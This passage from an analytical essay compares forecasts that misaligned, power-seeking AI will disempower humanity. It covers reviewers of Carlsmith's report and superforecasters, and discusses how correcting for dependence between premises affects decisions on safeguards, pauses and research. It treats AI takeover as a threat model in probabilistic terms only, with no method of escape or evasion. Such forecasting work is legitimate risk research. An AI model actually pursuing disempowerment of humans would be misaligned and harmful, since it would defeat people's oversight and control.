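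The disagreement between reviewers is much larger than any of these changes. The nine reviewers' products range from 0.00002% to 44%, a factor of about two million. Without Thorstad, the lowest is Garfinkel's 0.4%, and the factor is still more than 100. Soares's total was above this range, at over 77%. The estimates from superforecasters who answered alone range from zero to 16%. Selection for forecasting skill doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When members of Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters, discussed the report, nearly all of them put the probability of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more, while the Good Judgment medians for the first five premises multiply to 0.5%.

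Dividing one person's answers by another's shows which premises cause the disagreement.

| Premise | Kokotajlo's answer divided by Garfinkel's | Carlsmith's divided by the superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 3. Alignment problem | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 3.2 | 8.0 |
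| 6. Existential catastrophe | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| All six | 108 | 25 |

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel disagree most about alignment. The superforecasters think the alignment problem is more likely than Carlsmith does, but they are much more confident that people would contain the damage. They also doubt premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that question as largely philosophical, and a better forecasting method wouldn't settle it. With his 95% for premise 6, the product of the superforecasters' probabilities would be 0.5%.

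Some of the disagreement may come from the format. If Kokotajlo's 65% and Garfinkel's couple of percent are closer to what they believe than the products of their stage probabilities are, they differ by a factor of about 30 instead of 108, which is still larger than any correction for dependence in the table.

### When a correction changes a decision

A correction matters to a decision only if it moves the total past the point where the best choice changes. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that would remove a tenth of the risk, and thinks it worth adopting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The government should then adopt the safeguard if the total is at least 1%. With Carlsmith's answers, it should adopt the safeguard whether the corrected total is 1.8%, 5.1% or 12%. With Garfinkel's, it should reject the safeguard at 0.4% and adopt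 it at 2%. The superforecasters' overall estimate is right at the 1% threshold.

The important figures for the Future Fund were 15% and 3%. The survey's ordinary average is 17.3% when each respondent's answers are kept together and 9.7% when they are mixed, and neither is near 3%. Only switching to log-odds brings the average below 3%. A funder comparing the expected harm with the cost of preventing it should use the ordinary average, so the survey gave the fund little reason to change direction. The essay's author, a health economist, also thinks that most work on reducing AI risk that was worth its cost at the higher estimates would still be worth it at 1.6%.

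Dependence can matter even when correcting for it leaves the total on the same side of the decision threshold, because it helps identify what would be worth finding out. In the earlier example with alignment difficulty as a shared cause, the total is 7.1%, but it would be 13% if alignment were known to be hard and 1.2% if it were known to be easy. Suppose a long pause in AI development is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. At 7.1%, the government wouldn't adopt the pause. But it should be willing to pay for research that could show whether alignment is hard, since learning that it is would justify the pause. The government couldn't see the value of this research from a single total of 5.1% or 7.1%.

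Disagreements between people can guide research in the same way. In the survey, the self-described experts put the chance that a misaligned AGI would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents. That stage accounts for more than half of the difference, on a log scale, between the products of the two groups' stage probabilities. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree most about this stage. A government deciding about the pause would probably benefit more from evidence on how well institutions contain a system that is already causing damage than from a better estimate of the correlations.
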